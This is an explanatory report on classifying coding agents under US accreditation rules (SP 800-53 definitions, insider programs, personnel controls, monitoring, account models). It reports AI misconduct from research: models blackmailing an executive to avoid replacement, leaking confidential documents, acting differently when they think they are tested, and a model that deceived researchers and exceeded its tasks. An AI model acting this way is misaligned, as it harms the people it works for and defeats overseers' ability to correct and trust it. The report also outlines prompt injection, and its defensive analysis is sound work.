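# Insider, User or Software Process: How Security Accreditation Should Classify a Coding Agent

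## What does an accreditor authorize, and who counts as a user, an insider or a process?

Security accreditation is how a government decides whether a computer system is safe enough to run. In the United States it ends with an authorization to operate (ATO), a signed decision in which a senior official, the authorizing official (AO), lets the system run and accepts the risk that remains despite its protections. The system's owners provide the evidence by showing that they have met a set of controls, which are security requirements they choose from a catalog. The main US catalog is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as Special Publication (SP) 800-53. "Accreditation" is the older term. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS, 2015) marked it for deletion in its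 glossary, CNSSI 4009, because the current process uses "authorization" instead.

A coding agent is a language model with tools that reads a repository (the store of a project's source code), edits files, runs commands and may open or merge changes with little human input. It fits the catalog badly because NIST wrote some controls for people, whom an agency screens and trains, and others for programs, which an agency inventories, confines and tests. A coding agent holds credentials and makes choices, as an employee does, but it is software, and text that it reads can steer it. Whoever writes up its security has to decide which controls apply, and the official definitions only partly answer that question.

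### The parts of a coding agent

A coding agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a file on its own. A second program, the runtime, connects it to a computer by sending it text, reading its replies and carrying out the actions they specify. The available actions are the agent's tools. Typical tools read and edit files, search the repository, fetch web pages and run commands in a shell, the text interface through which a user can start other programs on the machine. Some actions need credentials, such as a token that lets the runtime send changes to the server where the team keeps its code. Developers write standing directions, such as how to run the tests and which folders to leave alone, in plain-text instruction files that are usually kept in the repository.

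In a typical session, a developer might ask the agent to fix a failing test. The runtime sends the model that request, the instruction files and a list of the tools. The model returns a tool call, such as a request to read the test file. The runtime reads the file, adds its contents to the earlier text and sends everything back to the model. The model then returns an edit or a command that runs the tests, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or the runtime reaches a limit.

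The developer's request, the source code and the output of commands all reach the model as text in one stream, and nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from data. This makes prompt injection possible. Someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a code comment or a bug report, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Instruction files deserve particular suspicion because anyone who can change them can redirect the agent for every developer on the project.

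An agent's list of tools is a poor guide to what it can reach. An agent with a shell can reach whatever the account it runs under can reach, unless something else confines it. That may include passwords in configuration files, other projects on the same machine, public package registries and the internal network. The agent's effects also outlast the session. A build script it changed runs later, on another server and under another account, and merged changes may end up in software the public uses.

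The parts of a coding agent often have different owners. The runtime may be on a developer's laptop while a vendor hosts the model. The hosted model appears to be what NIST calls an external system service, one whose security controls the agency neither implements nor assesses directly. The agency issues the credentials. The instruction files come from anyone with write access to the repository, and in an open-source project that may include people outside the government.

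### From categorizing a system to monitoring it

The procedure for granting an ATO is NIST's Risk Management Framework. *Authorization to Operate (ATO)*, a guide from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), lists the framework's seven steps as the agency carries them out: prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor.

Preparation mostly involves assigning responsibilities. At CMS, the business owner, whose program needs the system, appoints an information system security officer (ISSO), and the security group assigns an adviser on cyber risk. The team then categorizes the system by how bad a breach would be. It rates the possible loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability separately as low, moderate or high, where high means a severe or catastrophic effect. The highest of the three ratings sets the level for the whole system. For a development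 environment, that may well be the integrity rating, because tampered code can do damage wherever it later runs. The categorization does not depend on whether a coding agent resembles a person or a program.

Control selection depends at least in part on the level, which gives the team a starting set of controls to adjust to the system at hand. The team then implements the controls and documents how. It doesn't have to build all of them, because a system on an agency's cloud platform can inherit protections that the platform's operators already maintain. Under the CMS guide, the ISSO documents the inherited protections first.

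Next, the assessor, who may be a person, a group or an outside organization, tests whether the controls are in place and work as intended. CMS also requires a penetration test, in which testers try to break in. The ISSO should request it at least three months before the ATO deadline. The project team has 25 days to fix what the testers find, and anything still open after that goes into a plan of action and milestones, a dated list of repairs.

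Such open items do not by themselves prevent an ATO. The AO weighs them with the rest of the package and makes what CMS calls a "risk-based decision". The ISSO runs most of the process and assembles the evidence, and the assessor reports how well the controls work, but only the AO can accept the risk. Under NIST's definition, that acceptance covers risk to the agency, individuals, other organizations and the nation. An AO who signs for a development platform with a coding agent on it also accepts the risk of the agent's mistakes, even if the package describes them poorly.

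After the authorization is signed, the agency monitors the system. A CMS authorization generally lasts three years or until a major change. Some agencies replace the fixed term with continuous authorization, which depends on constant monitoring.

The AO authorizes a system, and the authorization boundary encloses its components. Separately authorized systems stay outside, even when they connect to it. CMS, which still calls this the "accreditation boundary" in places, wants the diagram to show both what the team maintains and what the system uses but someone else maintains. An agency could draw the boundary around the runtime and leave a vendor's model outside as a connected service, or it could host the model itself and put everything inside.

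However the agency classifies the agent, the runtime is a system component in NIST's sense, an identifiable piece of information technology, and belongs in the software inventory. The open question is whether the agent also belongs in the register of accounts, or among the people whom the agency screens and trains.

### How the catalog works

A control in SP 800-53 is a short requirement with a code. AC-6, for example, belongs to the access control family and requires least privilege, which means that each entity gets only the resources and permissions its function needs. Enhancements add requirements to a control, as AC-6(9) does by requiring a log of every use of privileged functions. Many controls also contain blanks that the agency fills in, such as how often a review must take place.

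NIST groups controls into baselines, one each for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, and lists them in a companion volume, SP 800-53B. A team can tailor a baseline to its system by dropping controls that do not apply, adding others, or proposing compensating controls, which give comparable protection where the team cannot meet the originals. An overlay is tailoring done in advance for a whole class of systems, and it may be stricter or looser than the baseline. NIST is planning overlays for AI. The team records the tailored controls in the system security plan, which describes the system and how it meets each requirement.

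The SP 800-53 catalog changes slowly. NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* records that Release 5.2.0, of August 2025, added one control and two enhancements, revised some existing ones and left the baselines unchanged. The definitions below come from Revision 5, which this release updates.

In an appendix to the catalog, NIST marks each control by whether the system typically implements it by technical means or the organization does so through people. Access enforcement and the enhancement on privilege levels for code execution are system controls. Insider threat training and separation of duties are organizational controls. NIST calls the marks notional, so they are not a rule, but they give a first indication of which controls will cause trouble for coding agents, since a technical limit on access works on a program much as it works on a person and a training course does not.

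### What turns on the classification

The ISSO classifies the agent one control at a time while writing the security plan, by deciding whether words such as "user" or "individual" in each control include the agent. The framework has no separate step for classifying it as an insider, a user or software. Two ISSOs with the same product could decide differently and write quite different plans.

Some controls apply to a coding agent however it is classified. Least privilege applies to any entity, and NIST defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device, so an agent that connects to a server has to prove its identity. The classification matters when a control presupposes a human being. Personnel security, in NIST's definition, involves judging a person's conduct, integrity, judgment, loyalty, reliability and stability. An agency can measure how reliably an agent performs,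 but it is hard to say what checking its loyalty would involve.

How the agent is classified also changes the evidence it needs. Beyond its core set of documents, CMS often requires others, including job descriptions and personnel policies, the accounts and group memberships for each component, software inventories, and material on malware protection. An ISSO could file the agent under any of these. If it is filed under personnel policies, the assessor will look for something like a supervisor and rules of conduct. If it is filed under accounts, it needs an owner, a list of permissions and a log. If it is filed as software, it needs a version number, scan results and proof of confinement.

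NIST's two definitions of trustworthiness reflect a similar difference. The first applies to a person or enterprise and concerns their qualifications, capabilities and reliability in fulfilling responsibilities. The second applies to a system and concerns how far it can be expected to protect information across the full range of threats. Evidence that an agent meets one definition is only weak evidence that it meets the other. For example, a coding agent with an excellent record of finished tasks may still follow instructions in a malicious comment.

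CNSS also gives two definitions of accountability. Under the first, an individual whom an organization has entrusted with equipment or information must answer to the proper authority for its loss or misuse. The second is the technical goal of being able to trace actions uniquely to the entity that performed them. An agent with its own account and a good log can satisfy the second definition but not the first, because no authority can discipline it or take away its clearance. A human therefore has to answer for the agent, and whether the agent is classified as an insider, a user or a process largely determines whether that person is a supervisor, the owner of an account, or the owner of the system in which the software runs.

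### "User" can mean a process

SP 800-53 and CNSSI 4009 share much of their vocabulary, and for most of the relevant terms one borrows from the other.

| Term | SP 800-53, Revision 5 | CNSSI 4009 | Can software qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | An individual, or a process acting for one, with authorized access | Same in substance (2015) | Yes, if it acts for an individual |
| Organizational user | An employee, or an individual with equivalent status | None that NIST's glossary lists | No |
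| Privileged user | A user with authority for security functions that ordinary users lack | Same (2015) | Yes, by way of "user" |
| Insider | Any person with authorized access to an organizational resource | Source of the SP 800-53 wording (2022) | No |
| Non-person entity | No entry | A non-human entity with a digital identity (2022) | Yes |
| Mobile code | Remote software that runs locally although the recipient did not install or start it | Same, with examples (2015) | Yes, by definition |

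The important words in the definition of a user are "(system) process acting on behalf of an individual". They come from CNSSI 4009, according to NIST's online glossary, which gathers definitions from many publications. NIST's *system user* entry also lists them under SP 800-37, which sets out the Risk Management Framework, and SP 800-171, which covers sensitive government information on contractors' systems. The Energy Department (DOE) has adopted the same wording in *User*. Under this definition, a coding agent that a developer starts and directs is a user.

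An agent that no developer starts is harder to classify. If a scheduler launches an agent every night to update a project's dependencies, it is unclear which individual the agent acts for. An older NIST definition of "agent", preserved in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, would cover this case because it includes programs that act for a person *or organization*. The SP 800-53 definition of a user includes a process only if it acts for an individual. FIPS 200, the federal standard on minimum security requirements, counts any process with authorized access, whomever it acts for. The nightly agent is therefore plainly a user under FIPS 200 but only arguably one under SP 800-53. An agency can satisfy the SP 800-53 wording by naming a responsible individual for every agent, but this does not ensure that the individual knows what the agent did.

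Other NIST publications define a user differently. One on cryptographic keys defines a user as "a human entity". NISTIR 5153, an older report, defines it as a "human or machine" that has an ID, authenticates before it gets access, is the subject of access decisions, and is held accountable for its actions through the audit system. A coding agent with its own account would meet this definition if an audit trail is enough for accountability. NIST warns that the entries in its *Glossary* are not "official" or "preferred" definitions, so an ISSO cannot simply pick the most convenient one. For a system assessed against SP 800-53, the definition in SP 800-53 is the most appropriate.

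That publication divides users into organizational and non-organizational ones, and the agent fits neither class well. NIST's *organizational user* entry defines an organizational user as an employee or an *individual* of equivalent status, such as a contractor or guest researcher. Citizenship may be a condition of that equivalent status. A process is not an individual, but it would be odd to class an agency's own coding agent as non-organizational, because that class covers all other users, including members of the public. The catalog avoids the problem in IA-2, the control on identifying organizational users, which has the agency tie each process to the user for whom it acts, so the agent is treated according to its developer's status.

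If a coding agent works under the developer's own account, the log records the agent's actions under the developer's name. NIST defines non-repudiation as protection against an individual who falsely denies an action. A developer who says the agent did something may be telling the truth, but unless the agent has a separate identity, no one can confirm this from the log.

A privileged user is any user with authority to perform security-relevant functions that ordinary users may not perform. Since a process can be a user, it can also be a privileged user. The definitions in NIST's *privileged user* entry vary between "a user that" and "a user who", but this probably has no bearing on whether a process qualifies, because SP 800-172 uses "that" and its companion for assessors, SP 800-172A, uses "who" in an otherwise identical sentence.

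Under the definition, a privileged user is "authorized (and therefore, trusted)" to do these things, so trust follows from the authorization. Classifying a coding agent as a privileged user records that somebody decided to trust it, but is not evidence that it merits trust. For a human administrator, screening and training before authorization supply at least some of that evidence. NIST's guidance on security training describes a *privileged access account holder* as a user who needs additional training and must sign an acceptable use policy. A coding agent cannot undergo that training or sign a policy in any useful sense.

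NIST defines a privileged *command* as "human-initiated", so it is unclear whether the term covers a command that an agent decides to run on its own, such as one that changes a firewall rule. One could say a human initiated it because a developer began the session, but that stretches "initiated" to cover what may be hours of unattended work. On a strict reading, enhancements that restrict privileged commands would not apply to the agent at all, although it can issue such commands faster than any administrator. That result would be absurd, so an ISSO should explicitly include the agent in those controls.

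### "Insider" nearly always means a person

SP 800-53 defines an insider as "any person with authorized access to any organizational resource", without the extension to processes that is usual in definitions of "user". The Energy Department offers the clearest comparison because it defines both "user" and "insider" for the same staff. Its user may be a process, but DOE's *Insider* defines an insider as "any person" with access. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, also defines an insider as a person, and includes people who once had access or who only have knowledge of an organization's resources. Britain's National Protective Security Authority uses a similar definition.

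The reading that a user may be a process but an insider must be a person therefore holds for SP 800-53 and most related documents, but not all of them. NIST's *insider* entry also gives a definition from SP 800-82, the guide to securing industrial control systems, in which an insider is "an entity inside the security perimeter" that has authorized access and uses it in a way that those who granted it did not approve. Two other NIST guides repeat this definition. All three share their wording with RFC 4949, an internet engineering glossary from 2007, so they amount to one precedent.

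The word "entity" would let the definition cover software. A coding agent that obeys a hidden instruction and sends a password file to a stranger fits it exactly. But the definition also requires misuse, so the agent would become an insider only when it went wrong, and an accreditor has to classify it before that. The British authority had much the same difficulty with people. Until 2023 it defined an insider as a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorized purposes. NPSA then switched to a definition based on access or knowledge alone, past or present.

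The term "insider threat" suits an agent better than "insider" does, because NIST's definition covers harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly" and so requires no proof of motive. Prompt injection looks much like the unwitting case, in which an outsider tricks an employee into misusing legitimate access. But the definition still requires an insider, and therefore a person.

An agency can still apply insider controls to an agent. Tailoring lets a team add controls to a baseline, so the ISSO can borrow useful ones, such as monitoring for unusual activity. But SP 800-53, as worded, does not require an agency to treat the agent as an insider.

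### Non-person entities and mobile code

The term that best fits a coding agent is *non-person entity (NPE)*, from the 2022 edition of CNSSI 4009. NIST's entry for the term describes something with a digital identity that "acts in cyberspace, but is not a human actor", and it names software objects among the examples. An agent with its own account or certificate easily meets this definition, but one that works only through its developer's login may not, because it has no digital identity of its own.

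Calling a coding agent a non-person entity does little, however, to determine how an accreditor should treat it. The same entry also covers organizations, hardware and "information artifacts", so the label applies to both a printer with a certificate and an agent that rewrites the payroll system. It does not indicate a level of trust or privilege, and it does not appear in the glossary of SP 800-53. The other labels can still apply. A process that acts for a developer can be both a user and a non-person entity, and NIST's *privilege* entry, also from CNSSI 4009, refers to privileges granted to an "entity", which need not be human.

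"Process" has no entry in SP 800-53, although the definition of a user depends on it. The closest guidance comes from two older access control terms, subject and object. A subject is an individual, process or device that causes information to flow or changes the state of the system, while an object is a passive thing that contains or receives information. NIST lists processes under both. A coding agent is a subject when it edits a file, and an object when someone else edits its instruction files or feeds it a poisoned bug report. The catalog's controls on users deal mainly with the first situation.

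NIST's definition of *mobile code* can cover a coding agent's shell commands, which the other definitions miss. It applies to programs, or parts of programs, that come from a remote system over a network and run locally "without explicit installation or execution by the recipient". The standard examples are JavaScript and ActiveX, which a web page can deliver to a browser. A runtime that a developer installed on purpose falls outside this definition. But when a vendor's servers host the model, each shell command starts as text on a remote machine, crosses the network and runs on the local one. If the runtime executes the command automatically, the recipient has not explicitly executed it.

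No NIST document applies the term to model output in this way. The definition arguably covers even a single command, because it includes parts of programs and a command can be a script of fifty lines. The agent's commands would fall outside the definition if the developer had to approve each one, since the recipient would then execute it explicitly, or if the agency ran the model on the same machine, since nothing would then arrive from a remote system. A one-line configuration change can therefore move the same product's commands in or out of the definition.

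### ISO/IEC 27001 and Australia's manual

Other catalogs draw these lines somewhat differently. ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, has no counterpart to the authorizing official. An outside body certifies the organization's management system, and the organization lists the controls it has chosen, with its reasons, in a statement of applicability. The companion guidance, ISO/IEC 27002, accommodates software more readily than SP 800-53 does. In its 2022 edition, the control on privileged access covers software components and services as well as users, and the control on identity management provides for non-human entities. Screening and awareness training still apply to personnel. Australia's Information Security Manual is closer to American practice because an authorising officer accepts a system's risk before it operates. The manual covers both people's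 accounts and service accounts, which programs use. Under either catalog, a coding agent would probably be treated as a non-human account with privileges, and there would be hardly any need to decide whether it is an insider.

### Three models

American practice has not settled how to classify a coding agent, but there are three main approaches. The insider model treats the agent as a trusted member of the organization who may become harmful or be subverted by someone else. The privileged-user model treats it as an account holder with powers that ordinary users lack. The untrusted-software model treats the agent, and the code it writes, as a program that the agency must confine and check. One agent can meet more than one of these definitions at once. When a developer starts it with an administrator's token and a vendor's server supplies its commands, it is a privileged user under the wording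 of SP 800-53, and the commands it runs are arguably mobile code.

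## What happens if the agent is treated as an insider?

The insider model starts from access that an organization has granted on purpose. An employee with a valid login and a good reason to open the files can do harm, maliciously or by mistake, that a firewall will not stop. Organizations respond by screening people before granting them access, training them, monitoring them and punishing misuse. A coding agent also has a valid login and a good reason to open the files, and the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have warned that a compromised agent can act as an insider threat. But only some of the standard measures act on access, and an ISSO will have trouble applying the rest to an agent because they act on a person.

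### Executive Order 13587 and the insider-threat program

The US government built its insider-threat programs around classified networks. President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in October 2011, the year after WikiLeaks began publishing US diplomatic cables. The order requires every agency that operates or accesses a classified computer network to run a program for detecting and preventing insider threats. Minimum standards followed in November 2012. The order and the standards both appear in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011).

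Under the standards, a program has to deter cleared employees from becoming threats, detect those who pose a risk, and limit the damage through administrative or investigative action. The agency must be able to monitor what users do on classified networks. It must train cleared employees within 30 days after they start work or gain access, and every year after. Employees also sign an agreement acknowledging that their network activity could be used against them in criminal, security or administrative proceedings. The program's staff combine the network data with what the agency knows about the person, which may include polygraph reports, foreign travel, financial disclosures, payroll records and disciplinary files.

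As written, none of this applies to a coding agent. The policy covers employees, and its definition of an employee lets an agency head add others who act on the agency's behalf, but only from "any other category of person". The standards are a minimum, however, so an agency could add its own rules for agents.

SP 800-53 turns the policy into a control, PM-12, which calls for an insider threat program with an incident team drawn from several disciplines. NIST notes that the same standards can protect sensitive unclassified information, so an agency without classified networks may adopt PM-12 voluntarily. For national security systems, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019) match the policy's duties to controls in the previous revision of SP 800-53. The practices covered include recording whole user sessions, analyzing the full text of privileged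 commands, and correlating audit records with information from nontechnical sources.

An agency must apply these overlays if the executive order requires it to have a program. One of the four overlays covers individual IT systems, regardless of their categorization. A development platform on a classified network is therefore subject to these controls whether or not anyone regards its coding agent as an insider, and the ISSO has to decide how far each control applies to the agent.

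### Separation of duties, dual authorization and monitoring

Separation of duties (AC-5) carries over most easily from human insiders to agents. The agency identifies duties that one party should not combine, then sets access rights to match. It can deny a coding agent the right to approve merges, alter the tests its code must pass, or edit its own logs. The control refers to the "duties of individuals", but NIST's discussion also allows duties to be divided among roles, and an agent can hold a role. The control does not depend on the agent's character, because the server blocks an unauthorized merge whatever the agent intends.

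Separation of duties assumes that the separated parties are unlikely to fail together. If each reviewer misses one malicious change in ten, two reviewers whose mistakes are independent would both miss only one in a hundred. Two copies of the same model, reading the same change with the same misleading comment in it, may well miss the same changes, which would leave the rate close to one in ten. An ISSO who lets one copy write code and another approve it therefore gains very little beyond separate accounts. A reviewing model from a different developer would probably help somewhat, though the two models may share weaknesses.

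Dual authorization, AC-3(2), requires two authorized individuals to approve a privileged command or another action the agency specifies. NIST presents it as a way to reduce insider risk. It works on an agent as long as the agent does not count as one of the two. If a developer asks for a change, the agent submits it under its own account and the same developer approves it, the log shows two parties although only one person was involved. An ISSO should count an agent and the developer who directs it as one party, and require a second person.

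Monitoring is in some respects easier with an agent than with an employee. The runtime can record every message to and from the model and every command that results, which is more than any agency records of a programmer's working day. AC-2(12) requires the agency to monitor accounts for atypical use, and SI-4(19) adds monitoring of individuals whom some source has identified as posing an increased risk. That source might be a personnel record or police report for a person, or a vendor's security notice or failed test for an agent. NIST warns that account monitoring can expose private facts about individuals, and this concern also applies to agents because the transcript includes whatever the developer typed.

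### Personnel controls

The personnel security family (PS) is where the model comes under most strain. After PS-1, which concerns policy and procedures, it has eight controls.

| Control | Requirement | Nearest equivalent for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| PS-2, position risk designation | Rate each position by the damage its holder could do | Rate the agent's role in the same way |
| PS-3, screening | Screen individuals before they get access, and rescreen them under set conditions | Tests by the developer or the agency, at best |
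| PS-4, termination | Disable access, revoke credentials, recover property, hold an exit interview | Revoke its tokens and keep its records |
| PS-5, transfer | Review access when a person changes jobs | Review access when the agent moves to another project |
| PS-6, access agreements | Have individuals sign the rules before they get access | None, although the responsible developer can sign |
| PS-7, external personnel | Hold outside providers to the agency's personnel rules | Apply it to the vendor's staff |
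| PS-8, sanctions | Keep a formal process for people who break the rules | None, although a responsible person may face sanctions |
| PS-9, position descriptions | Write security duties into job descriptions | A written statement of what the agent may do |

Two of these are more useful than they look. Under PS-2, the agency rates a position's risk before anyone fills it, so the control works for an agent without adjustment. If the agency would rate a job with the power to change the payroll code as high-risk for a person, it has no reason to rate the same power lower for a program. Under PS-7, the agency can write personnel requirements into its contract with the vendor, covering the engineers who train the model and operate the servers that host it, even though it cannot run a background check on the model itself.

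Screening is harder to adapt. PS-3 requires the agency to screen "individuals", and NIST's examples are background investigations and agency checks, which depend on a personal history. For classified systems, an enhancement requires the agency to verify that each individual with access has a clearance for the most sensitive information they can reach there. A coding agent cannot hold a clearance, so an ISSO who applied the insider model literally would have to keep agents off every classified system. An ISSO who reads "individual" as a human being can let the agent in, but then PS-3 provides no evidence that the agent is safe.

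Access agreements fail for a different reason. A person who signs one confirms that they have read and understood the rules and agrees to follow them. A model can generate the same statement on request, but this doesn't commit anyone to following the rules. The rules may still influence the model's behavior if they are included in its input as instructions, though that input also contains everything else the agent reads.

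Sanctions deter only those who have something to lose. A cleared employee who considers selling secrets could lose a salary, a career and possibly decades of freedom. An agent has none of these. An agency can withdraw the agent to contain the harm, but there is little reason to expect the prospect of withdrawal to improve the agent's behavior beforehand. Under NIST's AC-8 control, a system warns users at login that misuse may bring criminal penalties, but the control's discussion limits these banners to interfaces with human users, which excludes agents.

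An enhancement to AT-2, the awareness training control, has the agency teach its staff to recognize signs of an insider threat. NIST's examples include long-term job dissatisfaction, unexplained money, bullying and workplace violence, none of which a coding agent will show. Attempts to get information that the job does not require and serious violations of rules are also on the list, and these do apply to an agent. An agency can teach developers to notice and report both in the agents they supervise.

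### The 2025 experiments on blackmail and leaks

Personnel screening is partly a search for a disposition to betray. Experiments can test whether a language model can have anything like one, and the best-known experiment did much to popularize the insider analogy. In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Lynch and colleagues, working with the AI developer Anthropic, placed 16 models from several companies in simulated firms. Each model had a harmless business goal, access to the firm's email and the ability to send messages without approval. The researchers then told the models that the firm would soon replace them, gave them a goal that conflicted with the firm's new strategy, or did both.

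In the main scenario, the emails also revealed that the executive responsible for the replacement was having an affair. With both pressures present, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another scenario, the models could leak confidential documents to a competitor. Models from every developer behaved this way in at least some cases. Explicit instructions not to do so lowered the rates, but not to zero.

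These figures are out of date. The models tested are several generations old, and Anthropic reported in 2026 that its own models since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, no longer blackmail anyone in this test. The study was also artificial. The researchers left the models few ways to protect their goals except the harmful one, and at the time they knew of no such case in actual use. The models were also handling office email rather than writing code.

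Two findings still matter to an accreditor. First, the prospect of replacement, which ought to deter a human insider, was one of the conditions that led to the blackmail, and this is a further reason not to rely on sanctions. Second, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the trials in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. The comparison isn't clean, because the researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached. It still makes a good score on a recognizable test harder to interpret, and the blackmail scenario is now one of the most recognizable tests.

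### Alignment tests as a substitute for screening

An agency that cannot investigate a model's past might rely instead on the developer's alignment tests, which use staged tasks to check whether the model stays honest and keeps to what it was asked to do. These tests would be useless for screening if the developer released every model regardless of the results, but OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had fallen short on safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

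A security officer would recognize the reported failings. Citing an account in *The Wall Street Journal*, Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model did not follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and attempted actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, which would have made it attractive as a coding agent.

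The episode shows that alignment tests can catch a model that an agency would not want, and that a developer will sometimes act on the result against its own interests. But the tests are not equivalent to screening a person, where the government sets the criteria and makes the judgment. Here OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided what counted as falling short. An AO who accepts a released model on this basis is relying on a standard that the vendor can change, and can tell from the release alone only that the model passed, not by how much.

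The tests also examine the model, but the AO authorizes a system in which an agent runs with particular tools, credentials and instruction files. A model may have behaved well in the developer's staged tasks without having access to anything like the agency's build server. Good results for honesty are also not evidence that the model resists prompt injection.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) raises a broader objection. It uses "agentic insider threat" for an agent that has acquired a subtly wrong goal through training, without any outside attacker. Such an agent passes every test before deployment and misbehaves only in conditions the tests did not cover. The survey concludes that no evaluation before deployment can detect such an agent.

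That conclusion is true only by definition. A model that fails its tests, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, doesn't count as an agentic insider threat in this sense. The conclusion therefore can't be used to estimate how common the undetectable kind is, or how many bad models the tests remove first. Human screening has the same limit, since the spies who did the most damage had generally passed it, yet agencies still screen people. It does follow that an agency needs protections that still work after a model has passed.

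The catalog's SI-4(21) provides for additional monitoring of individuals during a probationary period, which suits a newly installed agent well. The agency could begin with a low-risk repository, read a large share of the transcripts and widen the agent's access only if they contain nothing worrying. It could also run its own tests with the tools and instruction files that the agent will actually use. If the agency has decided to apply PS-3 to agents, the monitoring and tests together might support a case for a compensating control. The developer's test results belong with the evidence about the supplier. They would not support that case alone, because the ISSO cannot show that they give comparable protection.

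### Identical copies, shifting baselines and the question of motive

Even a well-adapted insider program assumes that most insiders are sound and tries to find the few who are not. Coding agents do not vary in that way, because if two hundred developers use copies of the same model, they all share its flaws. A hidden instruction in a shared library can, in a single afternoon, compromise every session that reads it. Under AC-2(13), the agency promptly disables the accounts of high-risk individuals, but disabling one agent's account after an incident would leave the other 199 with the same weakness.

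One advantage of the copies being the same is that their behavior elsewhere is evidence about the copy an agency is about to install. A new employee arrives with a thin record, whereas a model version that has been in use for three months may have worked through millions of tasks. This evidence is useful only to the extent that the vendor shares it, and it is weaker where the agency's tools or data are unusual. Still, it suggests that an agency should attach suspicion and trust to a configuration, meaning a model version together with its tools and instructions, rather than to a single account.

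Another objection is that an agent has no habits to measure deviations against. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, raises it in a sponsored post from the training company QA (2026). The post argues that insider programs are designed for people who keep fairly predictable hours, work within known roles and can explain themselves when questioned, and that AI agents do none of this. The opinion piece offers no measurements, but the point about hours is clearly right. NIST's examples of atypical use are access at odd times and from odd locations, and neither is much of a warning sign when a program works through the night on a server.

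The point about roles is weaker, because an agency can give an agent a narrower role than it could give an employee. An agent that updates one project's dependencies needs that repository, a package registry and little else. If it tries to open the personnel database, that is suspicious even without a record of past behavior. So the agency can replace the statistical baseline with a list of what the task requires. This works less well when an agent is used as a general assistant, as many developers do, debugging a website in the morning and rewriting a database script after lunch.

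One objection is that the insider model attributes motives to an agent that may have none. Talk of loyalty and betrayal can lead investigators to look for a grievance when they should be looking for a poisoned file. Defenders of the model reply that it concerns access, and the definitions support them, since NIST counts harm that an insider does unwittingly. The ISACA post similarly argues that AI systems can cause catastrophic outcomes without any motive if they have excessive permissions, weak oversight and exposure to manipulated inputs.

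The reply is correct, but much of an insider program depends on assumptions about motive. Separation of duties and monitoring don't, but PM-12 attaches special importance to human resources records because disgruntled behavior often precedes insider crime, and the national standards list deterrence first among a program's aims. Defending the model as purely about access means dropping these parts, which leaves mostly limits on accounts and the advice to expect harm from accounts with valid credentials.

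### Error, hijacking and an aim of its own

An ISSO can make the insider model more useful by separating the causes it groups together. Suppose a coding agent sends a configuration file containing a database password to an outside address. It may have made a mistake, such as pasting the file into a public debugging service while trying to repair a failed connection. Someone may have hijacked it through a comment in a package it had downloaded. Or it may have been pursuing an aim nobody had given it. The network log could look identical in all three cases.

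The agency should change the password whatever the cause, but the rest of the response depends on what went wrong. If the agent made a mistake, the agency should narrow its permissions and improve its instructions. If hostile text hijacked the agent, the security team has to find and remove that text and check every other session that read it, since the model itself may be no worse than its competitors. The most serious finding would be that the agent was pursuing an aim of its own. The agency would then have to withdraw that model version everywhere, inform the vendor and re-examine work it had already accepted, because the agent's earlier good conduct would no longer be reassuring.

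To tell the causes apart, investigators need the full transcript, including everything the agent read. They can also ask the agent why it acted as it did, as they would ask an employee, but they should give its answer less weight. A model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with what caused the action, and if the session was hijacked, the attacker may still be influencing what the agent says.

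The catalog covers some of these cases better than others. NIST's discussion of AC-2(13) describes high-risk users as those who intend to cause harm or "through whom adversaries will cause harm". The second description fits a hijacked agent almost exactly, and the first fits an agent with a harmful aim if we accept that an agent can have intentions. Neither fits an agent that only makes dangerous mistakes, but the agency specifies which risks count under the control, so the ISSO can add repeated serious error to the list.

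Some behavior falls between error and an independent aim. The reports about GPT-6.1 Astra describe a model that went beyond its assigned tasks. An agent might do that simply because an unauthorized application offered a quicker way to finish what its user had asked for. Insider programs have long dealt with employees who do much the same, such as one who borrows a colleague's password to meet a deadline. A reprimand may be enough for the employee, but the agency has to make sure that the application rejects the agent's request.

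## What happens if the agent is treated as a privileged user?

The main defense in the privileged-user model is permissions, which determine whether an application rejects an agent's request. An ISSO who adopts this model assesses the agent's account rather than its character, checking what the account can do, who approved it and what the log will show. Agencies already manage system administrators this way, by keeping their accounts few, limiting each one and recording its use. The model also fits the wording of SP 800-53, under which a process can be a user. It works poorly where a control depends on the account holder being a person, and a well-managed account offers little protection if someone tricks the agent into misusing it.

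### Three ways for an agent to hold access

The quickest arrangement is to run the agent in the developer's own session. Once the developer logs in to a laptop and starts the runtime, the agent can use whatever that login has unlocked, such as saved cloud credentials, keys for the code server and internal sites where the developer is already signed in. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, describes this as a common way to deploy agents for tasks such as software development. It warns that the agent can impersonate the user and act with broad access, and that an organization will struggle to keep a central register of agents running on people's laptops.

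A shared service account, which a team may already have for its build server, separates the agent from the developer. The log shows that a program acted, and the account keeps working when a developer leaves. But if three teams' agents use the same account, the log doesn't show which one acted, and the account needs every permission that any of the three needs. The agency can't cut off one misbehaving agent without stopping them all. Such accounts also tend to depend on an API key, a long-lived secret that anyone with a copy can use.

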